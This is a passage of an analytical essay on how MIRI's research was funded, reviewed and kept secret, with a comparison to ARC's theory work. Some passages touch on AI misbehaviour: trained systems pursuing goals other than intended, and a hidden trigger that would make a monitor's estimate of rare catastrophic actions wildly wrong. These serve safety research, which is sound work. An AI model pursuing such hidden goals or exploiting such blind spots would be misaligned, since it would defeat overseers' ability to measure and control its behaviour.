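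A university that promoted only people who published at the leading machine-learning conferences would put clear pressure on its researchers to conform. A mathematician there would have a better chance of promotion after switching to a popular topic, even if the unpopular one were more likely to prevent a catastrophe. Missing a promotion would not be evidence about which topic was more likely to prevent one.

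Another academic called MIRI's researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". That could mean they chose their problems badly, which would matter a great deal, or only that their papers didn't look like computer science. The reviewer had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, not very carefully, and was enthusiastic about the general area. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the field's usual methods, because other people would neglect them. This is a fair answer to a complaint about style, but it doesn't show that MIRI chose its problems well, since a group with poor judgement could say the same.

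Feedback is more useful when the reviewer gives a reason that someone could check. One academic asked why a MIRI paper had not used a standard forecasting method, which gives more weight to predictors that have done well so far. The question has a definite answer, though it may sound like a demand for conventional work. Soares pointed to an example in the paper in which long runs of questions all depend on one toss of a fair coin. After a run in which the coin landed heads, the standard method gives nearly all the weight to a predictor that always predicts heads, which does not help it predict the next toss.

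### Where a theory group can get feedback

Researchers in agent foundations have six main ways to find out whether they are on the right track:

| Channel | What it can reveal | Its main weakness for this research |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Whether a theorem follows from its assumptions | A correct theorem may have no bearing on real AI systems |
| Peer review | Errors, earlier work the authors missed, and whether specialists find the result new | Reviewers judge a paper by what it adds to their own subfield |
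| Funders' reviews | Whether the agenda is worth its cost, compared with others | Few people know the subject well and have no stake in it |
| Use by others | Whether the results help people with other problems | It may take decades, and people may use the mathematics for something unrelated to safety |
| Experiments | Whether an idea works in practice | A theory of ideal reasoners predicts little about any particular machine |
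| Internal critics | Flaws that only someone with full knowledge of the work would notice | They tend to share the group's assumptions |

Criticism from inside the group doesn't count as useful feedback under the definition above, but it can find real mistakes. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether people use its off switch. Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein at MIRI found that the method didn't work. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress, because anyone who knew why it failed would not build a system that relied on it.

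Experiments have been less informative. Ramana Kumar tried to get HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs, to reason about programs similar to itself. Soares said writing such an idea in code helped vet it, but the work went slowly because HOL itself needed development. Such an experiment can show that one form of self-reference works, but not whether a future AI will need it.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed the research

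Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months and examined five papers or results:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, on programs that reason about programs like themselves.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, on the best available estimates for problems that are too hard to compute exactly.
- *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical relations between them.
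- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning patterns when the answers may arrive very late.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what another new researcher would add, and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have helped with, since he was now one of its four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four read each written paper, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

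None of these eight outsiders assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on logical induction and reviewed the work themselves. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The advisors and staff then spent a day discussing what they had found.

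Few small institutes get such a careful hearing, but the conversations didn't always go well. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered that many of his explanations had not come across. Soares later blamed himself for not asking Dewey sooner to explain the ideas back to him.

### What the reviewers concluded

The reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. Open Philanthropy judged that the reviewed work was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

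One donor found this comparison unfair. The donor cared more about new theories than difficult theorems, and would have been delighted if a student working alone on AI safety had produced anything like MIRI's work. A reviewer replied that the reviews had considered the theories too. For example, an outside academic had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and had complained that the paper ignored how much computation was needed. That is a good reply, because even an original theory won't help if it is built on the wrong definitions.

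Most of the advisors also didn't think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

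One advisor, for example, criticized *Inductive Coherence* because it guarantees good probabilities only in the long run. A system can therefore be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. Anyone relying on a real system needs to know whether it is overconfident now. The advisor pointed to a more promising kind of research, in which others had found that a popular learning algorithm systematically overestimates how well things will turn out, and had then corrected the error.

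Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. It meant the grant partly as a reward for describing the alignment problem early and for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted a range of approaches in the field, and it admitted that its judgement of the research could be wrong. It expected that in two years it would want to see a clearer case that the research was relevant, impressive results on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

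### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his guesses about how outsiders would rate each paper. He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressive, with gaps in the proof |
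| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

He was right about the general tone. But he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good rating, and he had said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, poor reviews were hardly evidence against its research. MIRI made this prediction in advance, so it wasn't an excuse invented after poor reviews, but a group making no progress could have made the same prediction.

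MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticism as reasonable. It disagreed with the reviewers about the importance of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, though Soares conceded that neither was very compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* presented a method for respecting logical relations between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence* presented one for learning from patterns, such as the digits of pi. The simplest methods for these two tasks didn't work together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. MIRI concluded that it had either explained the papers badly or written papers whose importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

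One critic replied that appeals to misunderstanding made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic added that if MIRI couldn't convince Dewey in 100 hours, it seemed unlikely to convince other AI researchers.

Soares had, however, said that he would be very surprised by a review from an advisor who understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result, and still thought it had no bearing on the problem. This was a much better test than whether reviewers were impressed, because MIRI couldn't put such a disagreement down to misunderstanding.

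### How little a weak signal tells a funder

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a funder's trial, that one agenda in four is good and that a good one has a 50% chance of visible approval each year. In that example, worthless agendas never won approval. Now suppose they win it 40% of the time, perhaps because reviewers enjoy clever mathematics. After three years without approval, the chance that an agenda is good is

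(0.25 × 0.5³) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5³ + 0.75 × 0.6³) = 16%.

| Years without approval | If worthless agendas never win approval | If they win it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 22% |
| 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 3 | 4% | 16% |

Bringing the chance that an agenda is good down to 4% would take about 12 years of failure instead of three. A year's approval is also weak evidence, raising the chance only from 25% to 29%. A funder who waits three years and keeps every agenda that has won approval at least once will keep 87.5% of the good agendas and 78% of the worthless ones.

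More reviewers help only if they can disagree. Twelve who judge independently and all disapprove provide as much evidence as 12 years of failure. If shared training would have led them all to the same answer, they count as one reviewer, and the chance falls only to 22%. Open Philanthropy had 12 reviewers, counting its four advisors, and most had reason to judge MIRI's papers by the standards of ordinary computer science.

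One commenter made a similar point about the advisors, all of whom had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. Christiano was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's research. The panel therefore had some variety, but probably far fewer than 12 independent opinions.

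### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. One of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and the machine-learning community in general considered the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. After the review, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

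It matters how many people Open Philanthropy had asked, which it didn't say. If ten qualified researchers each had a 10% chance of loving the mathematics of a worthless agenda, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Logical induction was also a stronger result than the papers that had disappointed the academics a year earlier, so the new review didn't show that the academics had misjudged those papers. On balance, the views of Open Philanthropy's advisors still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research.

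Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the research had at least a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance while expecting the work to fail. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant based on one review alone. By then it had also funded several other AI safety groups, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

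The grant also depended on other donors' judgement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that MIRI had to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. If those donors took their lead from Open Philanthropy, their judgement was not independent.

### How a committee set the 2019 grant

Open Philanthropy explained the 2019 grant in much less detail. It saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and let a committee set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisors read material from several organisations, discussed them, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Each organisation's grant was the average of the amounts proposed for it. If four members proposed $0, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million for one organisation, it would receive $2 million, even though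 three of the four proposed that much or less.

This is a sensible way to combine opinions, but it doesn't produce new information about whether a theory will help. Open Philanthropy admitted that it vetted and oversaw these organisations less closely than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations went. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy planned to set any later grants the same way. The rising sums did not reflect increasingly favourable technical reviews.

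### Critics of agent foundations

In 2017, a few months before the large grant, Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's term for research that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought the best argument for this work was that people who don't know how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes when they design one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying but had three main doubts.

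He knew of no one who had used a complete description of this kind to fix or design a working AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with a rule for choosing the best action. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than that.

The research also had few advocates in the AI field. Dewey did not think poor communication explained this, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and praised some of them. However, he believed MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making that few professional philosophers had taken up, and he gave this as an example against his own argument.

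Finally, he saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He put the chance that mature agent-design research would significantly help at about 20% without such alternatives and about 10% with them. A 10% chance was enough for him to want someone to do the research, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

Soares answered with an example from software history. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This small choice was still causing security flaws decades later. He feared similar mistakes early in the design of advanced AI. The example shows that early choices can matter, but not that mathematicians can identify the important ones before anyone has built the system.

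Another commenter objected that Christiano's version of the alternative had received perhaps a tenth as much public scrutiny as MIRI's approach, so it might seem better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI.

Part of the difficulty was that people defended agent foundations for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguished four arguments:

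| Argument | What the research would have to provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into problems relevant to safety | It might also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of agency, even without an exact theory | Other research could provide this too, and a vague theory is too far removed from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may be too costly to use |
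| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI will behave | The same as for precise specification |

Only the incidental-utility argument leaves open whether other research matters more. Under the other three, aligning AI smarter than people requires this kind of work.

Prediction is much more ambitious than precise specification. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict some advanced AI system well enough to trust it, and the designers may choose which system. Prediction requires that people can do this for every AI system, including neural networks that nobody designed to be understood. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, did make it.

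Critics and defenders could therefore talk past each other. Evidence that the formalisms don't describe neural networks counts heavily against using them for prediction, but someone whose aim is deconfusion can accept that evidence and continue the work. This makes deconfusion harder to refute than prediction or precise specification, so outside feedback can do less to test it. Dewey suggested getting better evidence by applying early results to existing AI systems. If advanced systems would resemble present ones, a useful theory should already explain or fix something in them.

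### The advisors' forecast ten years later

Half of the advisors' 20 years have passed, and deep learning now dominates AI. Its systems write software and prove conjectures that had been open for years, so it seems likely to produce transformative AI before 2036, if it hasn't already. Agent foundations has contributed little to the methods companies use to align these systems, so the advisors' doubts about its usefulness have proved right so far.

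Soares had already accepted much of the forecast, so it settles less of the dispute than it might seem to. In 2016 he wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and he didn't expect its designers to understand its reasoning by default. He thought he differed from the advisors in being more pessimistic about aligning AI without understanding its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

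His second point has not held up, since MIRI's mathematics did not divert the field from deep learning. His first is still open. Present methods have produced useful systems, but nobody has shown that they will work on systems much more capable than people. Even if these methods fail, that would not vindicate agent foundations unless it could have done better.

The outside academics judged the mathematics less accurately. They thought the research in *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* was unlikely to be productive, but it had already led to logical induction. They could hardly have known this, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy not to tell them about that result.

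## Whether security shielded MIRI from correction

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, and over the next two years its largest funder gave it more money than ever. To critics of secure funding this looks like an institute that no longer had to listen to anyone. The charge has three premises:

1. Secure money removed MIRI's need to answer outsiders.
2. Outsiders would have told MIRI something useful.
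3. Without that information, MIRI's mistakes lasted longer.

There is good evidence that money made MIRI less accountable. The evidence is mixed on whether outsiders could have helped, and weak on whether mistakes lasted longer.

### Nondisclosed by default

Soares (2018) announced in November that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post their papers online, and according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

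One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but could convey it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could wait too.

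He also wanted researchers to concentrate on the problem instead of on how their work would look. He thought they would have important insights sooner if they felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to wide audiences.

The remaining reason was the danger that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, has a computer keep an upper and a lower bound for each number so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, helped researchers develop the programs that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. Soares reported that this worry made researchers hold back even in their own thinking, and that they thought more freely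 at closed retreats where they knew nothing would be shared outside the group.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and help researchers elsewhere. MIRI would also have to work at keeping secrets and would get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers. It planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment, and Soares wasn't very worried about helping others less, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He also said that losing collaboration with outsiders who worked on the same problems was a real drawback. One student planning a dissertation in the area wrote that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's unpublished insights.

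MIRI therefore gave up outside feedback knowingly, because it thought the time and freedom it gained were worth more.

### How money made secrecy possible

Soares wrote that the policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier. He said it "now seems workable" because MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength and because funding was less of a bottleneck. An institute that has to win over new donors every year can't easily hide its work from them.

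An analyst who reviewed AI safety charities each year for donors worried that large reserves free an organisation from having to convince anyone of its value. MIRI's new policy made this worse, because the analyst couldn't tell whether MIRI was doing important secret research, had produced nothing publishable, or enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. Large donors could have read the unpublished work and vouched for it, but the analyst saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

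Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.3 million in 2019 and $4.38 million in 2020. It is unclear how much of MIRI's unpublished work Open Philanthropy saw. The review behind its 2017 grant concerned logical induction, which MIRI had already published. Open Philanthropy said that for the 2019 and 2020 grants the committee read material the organisations had submitted, but MIRI's submissions are not public. The committee may have seen confidential results, as Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey had in 2016, but Open Philanthropy mentioned no new technical review when it explained the 2020 grant.

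Smaller donors saw less. In its December appeal, MIRI (2019) told them that progress on the 2017 research directions was slower than expected but steady. Soares said he felt less confused each week. As an example of this kind of progress, he described realising that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he didn't name. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon", but donors had no way to check whether that was likely.

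This was one reason the fundraiser fell about $400,000 short of its target. Two months later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million, about 19 times the shortfall. After that, small donors' doubts put hardly any pressure on MIRI to explain itself.

### Motives for secrecy other than money

Secure funding allowed MIRI to be secretive but doesn't explain why it wanted to be. In 2016, when MIRI was still short of money, Open Philanthropy's reviewers noted its limited contact with academia, and MIRI was keeping logical induction confidential. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done much the same with an earlier theory of decision-making. MIRI also began its private research in spring 2017, months before the first large grant. With secure funding, MIRI could make its existing habit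 of secrecy a general rule.

Like MIRI, the AI safety start-up Conjecture made nondisclosure its default. It wanted to think about the long-term effects of each result before releasing it, instead of trying to limit the damage afterwards.

Researchers can also become isolated without keeping any secrets. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the AI safety community built its own system for training and funding researchers and publishing their work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. MIRI felt a similar urgency in 2018. A poorer institute with the same fears might have wanted as much secrecy, but it would have had to find donors willing to pay for research they couldn't see.

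### Whether outsiders could have helped

MIRI had reasons to expect little from outsiders. Soares kept meeting people who had read its papers but deeply misunderstood what the research was for. He concluded that they hadn't gained much from his attempts to explain it.

An outside defender of the policy added that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Universities and companies took little interest. A few independent researchers engaged with it, but they were already saying they didn't see why the approach would succeed. The defender thought they could hardly give MIRI more negative feedback unless they proved that the research would fail, which seemed unlikely.

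Such critics could be more specific than this suggests. One reader of the 2018 announcement doubted that MIRI could build the understandable AI it wanted, because any program able to recognise cats would be very complicated, whatever it was made of. Even if designers built it from parts each small enough for a person to grasp, with few connections between them, the reader thought the whole would probably still be incomprehensible.

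MIRI may have had a good answer, and outsiders don't know whether this problem contributed to the programme's failure. But the objection concerned exactly what the programme had to achieve, and the reader thought of it from a short, abstract description. Someone who had seen the research could have asked much sharper questions.

Another reader argued that one team may overlook a fatal flaw but several teams are unlikely to overlook the same one. If each team has a 30% chance of missing it, and they work independently, the chance that three teams all miss it is

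0.3³ = 2.7%.

MIRI had relaxed its hiring standards, but it still wanted people whose research taste was fairly close to its own. Soares told potential recruits that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. Three MIRI researchers checking one another would therefore be more likely to share a blind spot than three separate teams would.

MIRI also benefited from the outside response to work it did publish. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about the danger that a developer trains an AI system for one goal and gets one that pursues another. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had many children, but people use birth control. MIRI said producing the paper had significantly clarified its thinking, and that it was "extremely happy"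 with the conversations and research that followed elsewhere.

MIRI could also have gotten feedback without publishing, by showing the 2017 directions in confidence to a few researchers with no stake in them. It had already done something similar with logical induction, so fear of helping AI capabilities doesn't explain why it would go without outside criticism altogether.

### What former staff reported

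In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described secrecy even among colleagues. She recalled that MIRI told her and others not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. If the rule worked as she described, many of the people best able to spot a mistake never heard about the research.

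Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive because they thought open discussion could bring it closer. She argued that a group tends to stop learning from outsiders when it believes the world's future depends on its few members.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on a few points. His main example was a plan in which an AI system would help a small group prevent a catastrophe. He said he had offered it as his best concrete idea, without much confidence that it would work, and had not meant that MIRI in particular must carry it out. His reply doesn't mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Much of Taylor's essay concerns mental health crises among people around MIRI, which one commenter attributed to a different social circle. That dispute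 is serious, but it doesn't affect whether the rule existed.

Taylor's account of life inside MIRI differs from Soares's 2018 announcement. He presented the policy partly as a way to let researchers share ideas with one another first and consider the dangers of publication later. Taylor had left by then, so MIRI may have relaxed the rule after her time.

Soares expected MIRI's secrecy policy to make research significantly faster, but former staff disagreed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research, and his impression was that this slows it down significantly. Highly secretive work had also left him somewhat burned out. He wrote that there was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never learned what.

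Soares relied largely on what researchers had told him about closed retreats and rooms, while Demski had seen the policy in operation for more than five years, which makes Demski a better witness to its long-term effects. But Demski did much of his research in public, and neither man could measure how fast the same work would have gone under the other arrangement.

A member of a later private project with Soares described reasons for and against secrecy. The team worried that sharing its ideas might carry, say, a 15% chance of significantly speeding up AI capabilities, whether or not the project succeeded. If an inexperienced team was unlikely to succeed, publishing could do more harm than the project could do good. But once the team had real research directions, this member wanted more openness, because nobody could give useful feedback without knowing the details.

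Buck Shlegeris, who did technical research and recruitment at MIRI, took questions from the public in 2019 in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He warned that there were many questions about his unpublished work that he couldn't answer. He also wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think their direction is misguided. Disapproval alone means little in such a field, so researchers have to look at the critics' reasons. But critics can't give detailed reasons for doubting work they haven't seen.

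### Whether MIRI's mistakes lasted longer

The 2017 research directions lasted from spring 2017 to December 2020, or about 3.7 years. MIRI might have recognised the failure earlier if it had published the work, but publishing would also have taken time. Suppose researchers had spent a fifth of their time on explanations. Over the same period they would have lost

0.2 × 3.7 years = 0.74 years

of research, or about nine months. Comments from outsiders would have had to save nine months of work before MIRI reached its conclusion any sooner.

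MIRI spent $13.8 million in 2019 and 2020, and its 2017 research directions were its largest programme. One decisive objection at the end of 2018 could therefore have freed several million dollars and two years of many people's work. Objections based on misunderstandings would have saved nothing, however many there were. But nobody has shown that a decisive objection existed, or that MIRI's leaders would have accepted it.

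MIRI's own account of how it changed course doesn't fit the charge well, because the change came when its researchers were more secluded than ever. When the pandemic began in March 2020, many of them moved to rural areas and lived together in small groups. MIRI reported that research then seemed to go faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments aimed at the most important questions. The researchers also changed direction more often, and MIRI described giving up on the 2017 directions as the biggest such change.

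The pandemic may have had little to do with it, since by then the programme had gone more than three years without the results its leaders wanted. But the episode shows that a secluded group can still notice that its work is failing. The 2017 directions involved writing software, which provided some checks that didn't depend on outsiders. A compiler can reject faulty code, but it can't measure whether a working program brings safe AI closer.

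Agent foundations offers a comparison, since the same general funds paid for both programmes but outsiders could see much more of one than of the other:

| | Agent foundations | 2017 research directions |
|---|---|---|
| Years at MIRI | 2013 to 2024 | 2017 to 2020 |
| What outsiders could see | The main papers and open problems | General descriptions |
| Who worked on it | A few mathematicians, mostly | Several leaders and most of the new engineers |
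| Why MIRI stopped | Its leaders thought the work was too slow | Its leaders lost hope, partly because the work was too slow |
| What others could build on | Theorems, definitions and lists of problems | Very little |

If secrecy made programmes last longer, the 2017 directions should have outlived agent foundations. Instead they lasted a third as long, but they were also far more expensive and took up the leaders' own time, which gave MIRI more reason to judge them quickly. The difference in secrecy was also smaller than it looks. MIRI said in 2020 that most of its other research was unpublished too, and that its public work was not representative.

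Openness more clearly affected what people could learn from the work. Around the end of 2018, Demski became convinced that he had been wrong to treat learning and decision-making as separate problems. He explained his reasons publicly and discussed them with another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who developed much of the argument in his own essay. Academic specialists also examined some of the public research, including a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted.

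Nothing similar happened with the 2017 directions. When they failed, Soares couldn't tell why, and outside researchers couldn't help him because they hadn't seen the work. Another group could now spend years on the same idea without knowing where MIRI got stuck. Even if secrecy didn't delay the decision to stop, it greatly reduced what others could learn from the failure.

### Why security makes failure easier to admit

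The best argument that security did not shield MIRI from correction is that secure funding makes it easier to admit failure. In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its main programme had largely failed, and it held no fundraiser. It said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. MIRI expected to spend $6–7.5 million in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had already awarded it $4.38 million for that year, or 58–73% of the budget. SFF had just added $563,000. An institute that had to raise its whole budget that month would have been tempted to play down the failure.

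MIRI had described 2019 in roughly those terms, in an appeal for $1 million. Soares admitted his disappointment in the appeal itself, and by the end of 2020 he had another year of poor results to consider, so the appeal wasn't necessarily misleading. One reader had found the 2019 report reassuring because it was somewhat negative and so didn't look like an attempt to win over donors. Still, MIRI made its bluntest admission in a year when it wasn't asking for money. It received the largest gifts in its history the following year, so the admission didn't frighten all donors away.

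Secure funding made it easier for MIRI to admit failure, but also to carry on. Soares had expected better results by December 2019, but MIRI could afford to continue for another year. In February 2020 it received funding for two more years. No outsider knew enough about the research to ask Soares which result he was waiting for or how long he would wait for it.

As Manso's model recommends, MIRI's funders protected it from the consequences of early failure, but they left it to MIRI's leaders to notice the failure. The leaders did notice and said so publicly, which we would not expect if secure funding had shielded MIRI from correction. But the funders could have reduced the risk of failure going unnoticed. They could have asked MIRI to let two or three independent researchers read its unpublished work in confidence each year and tell its leaders what they thought, without making the grant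 depend on those opinions.

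## Two theory institutes compared with MIRI

Like MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London have used donations to fund unusual theoretical research. Neither is known to have had reserves like MIRI's in 2021, yet both have operated for more than five years. ARC has also found a way to test its ideas on neural networks, while agent foundations research never had such a method.

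### Who paid for ARC

Paul Christiano, one of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, founded ARC in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave ARC two general support grants, first $265,000 and then, in November 2022, $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. Together they made up about 7% of the $20.2 million that ARC took in from 2021 to 2024.

The figures below come from tax filings summarised by Grantable and, for 2022, Intellispect. The 2022 assets are estimated from the other figures.

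| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Assets at year's end ($m) | Runway at next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 months |
| 2022 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 6 months |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 10 months |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 3.7 | – |

These are total assets, before subtracting debts, so the true runway may have been shorter. About half of the 2024 spending was a single $4.5 million grant to another organisation, probably METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and used to be part of ARC. Without that grant, ARC's assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about ten months at the same rate of spending.

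ARC's spending was therefore rising to match its funding, as MIRI's had before 2020. The two-year grant would have covered about eleven months of spending at ARC's 2022 rate but less than three at its 2023 rate. The early figures include the evaluation team, so they don't show how secure the theorists' funding was, but nothing in them suggests that ARC could have ignored its donors for several years.

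### From hidden knowledge to explaining networks

ARC first became known for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its ordinary output doesn't show it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist's account, gives the example of a system that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may correctly predict a normal picture even though its internal calculations reflect the burglary. The physicist found the problem sensible as philosophy but couldn't see what experiments to run on existing models.

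ARC later tried to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside trained networks, with formal verification, which proves that programs do what they should (Alignment Research Center). It hoped to find something like the informal arguments mathematicians use before they have a proof, and did not expect full proofs about large networks. For example, near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If primes were scattered at random, about one in 430 pairs of numbers two apart would consist of two primes, which suggests that there are infinitely many such prime pairs. A more careful argument corrects for primes not being quite random.

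ARC's underlying belief, which it calls the no-coincidence principle, is that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind that is not much longer than the fact itself. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its surprising behaviour should have an explanation too. The explanation could be as large as the network, and people might not understand it, but an algorithm could use it to predict what the network will do.

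In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around the narrower goal of predicting a network's average behaviour more accurately than by running it on random inputs. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) described this goal as more concrete than ARC's previous ones and more closely tied to useful applications.

### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI system would take a catastrophic action, and has a program that recognises such actions. If they are very rare, the obvious method of running the system on random inputs and counting catastrophes is hopeless.

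Now suppose someone who has studied the system finds that a catastrophe requires three conditions, that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing even one catastrophe by direct counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million, a million for each. At a billion runs a second, the first method would take 32 years and the second three thousandths of a second.

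The saving requires the conditions to be independent. Suppose a hidden trigger makes all three hold at once for one input in ten million. It would account for only a tenth of the times each condition holds, so each could still look like a one-in-a-million event. But the chance of a catastrophe would be at least 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times the estimate. An explanation is therefore useful only if it would reveal such a trigger.

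The matching sampling principle is a general version of this hope. If someone averages *N* random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. ARC believes that for every type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The estimator must meet three conditions:

1. It takes no more computation, up to a constant factor, than *N* runs.
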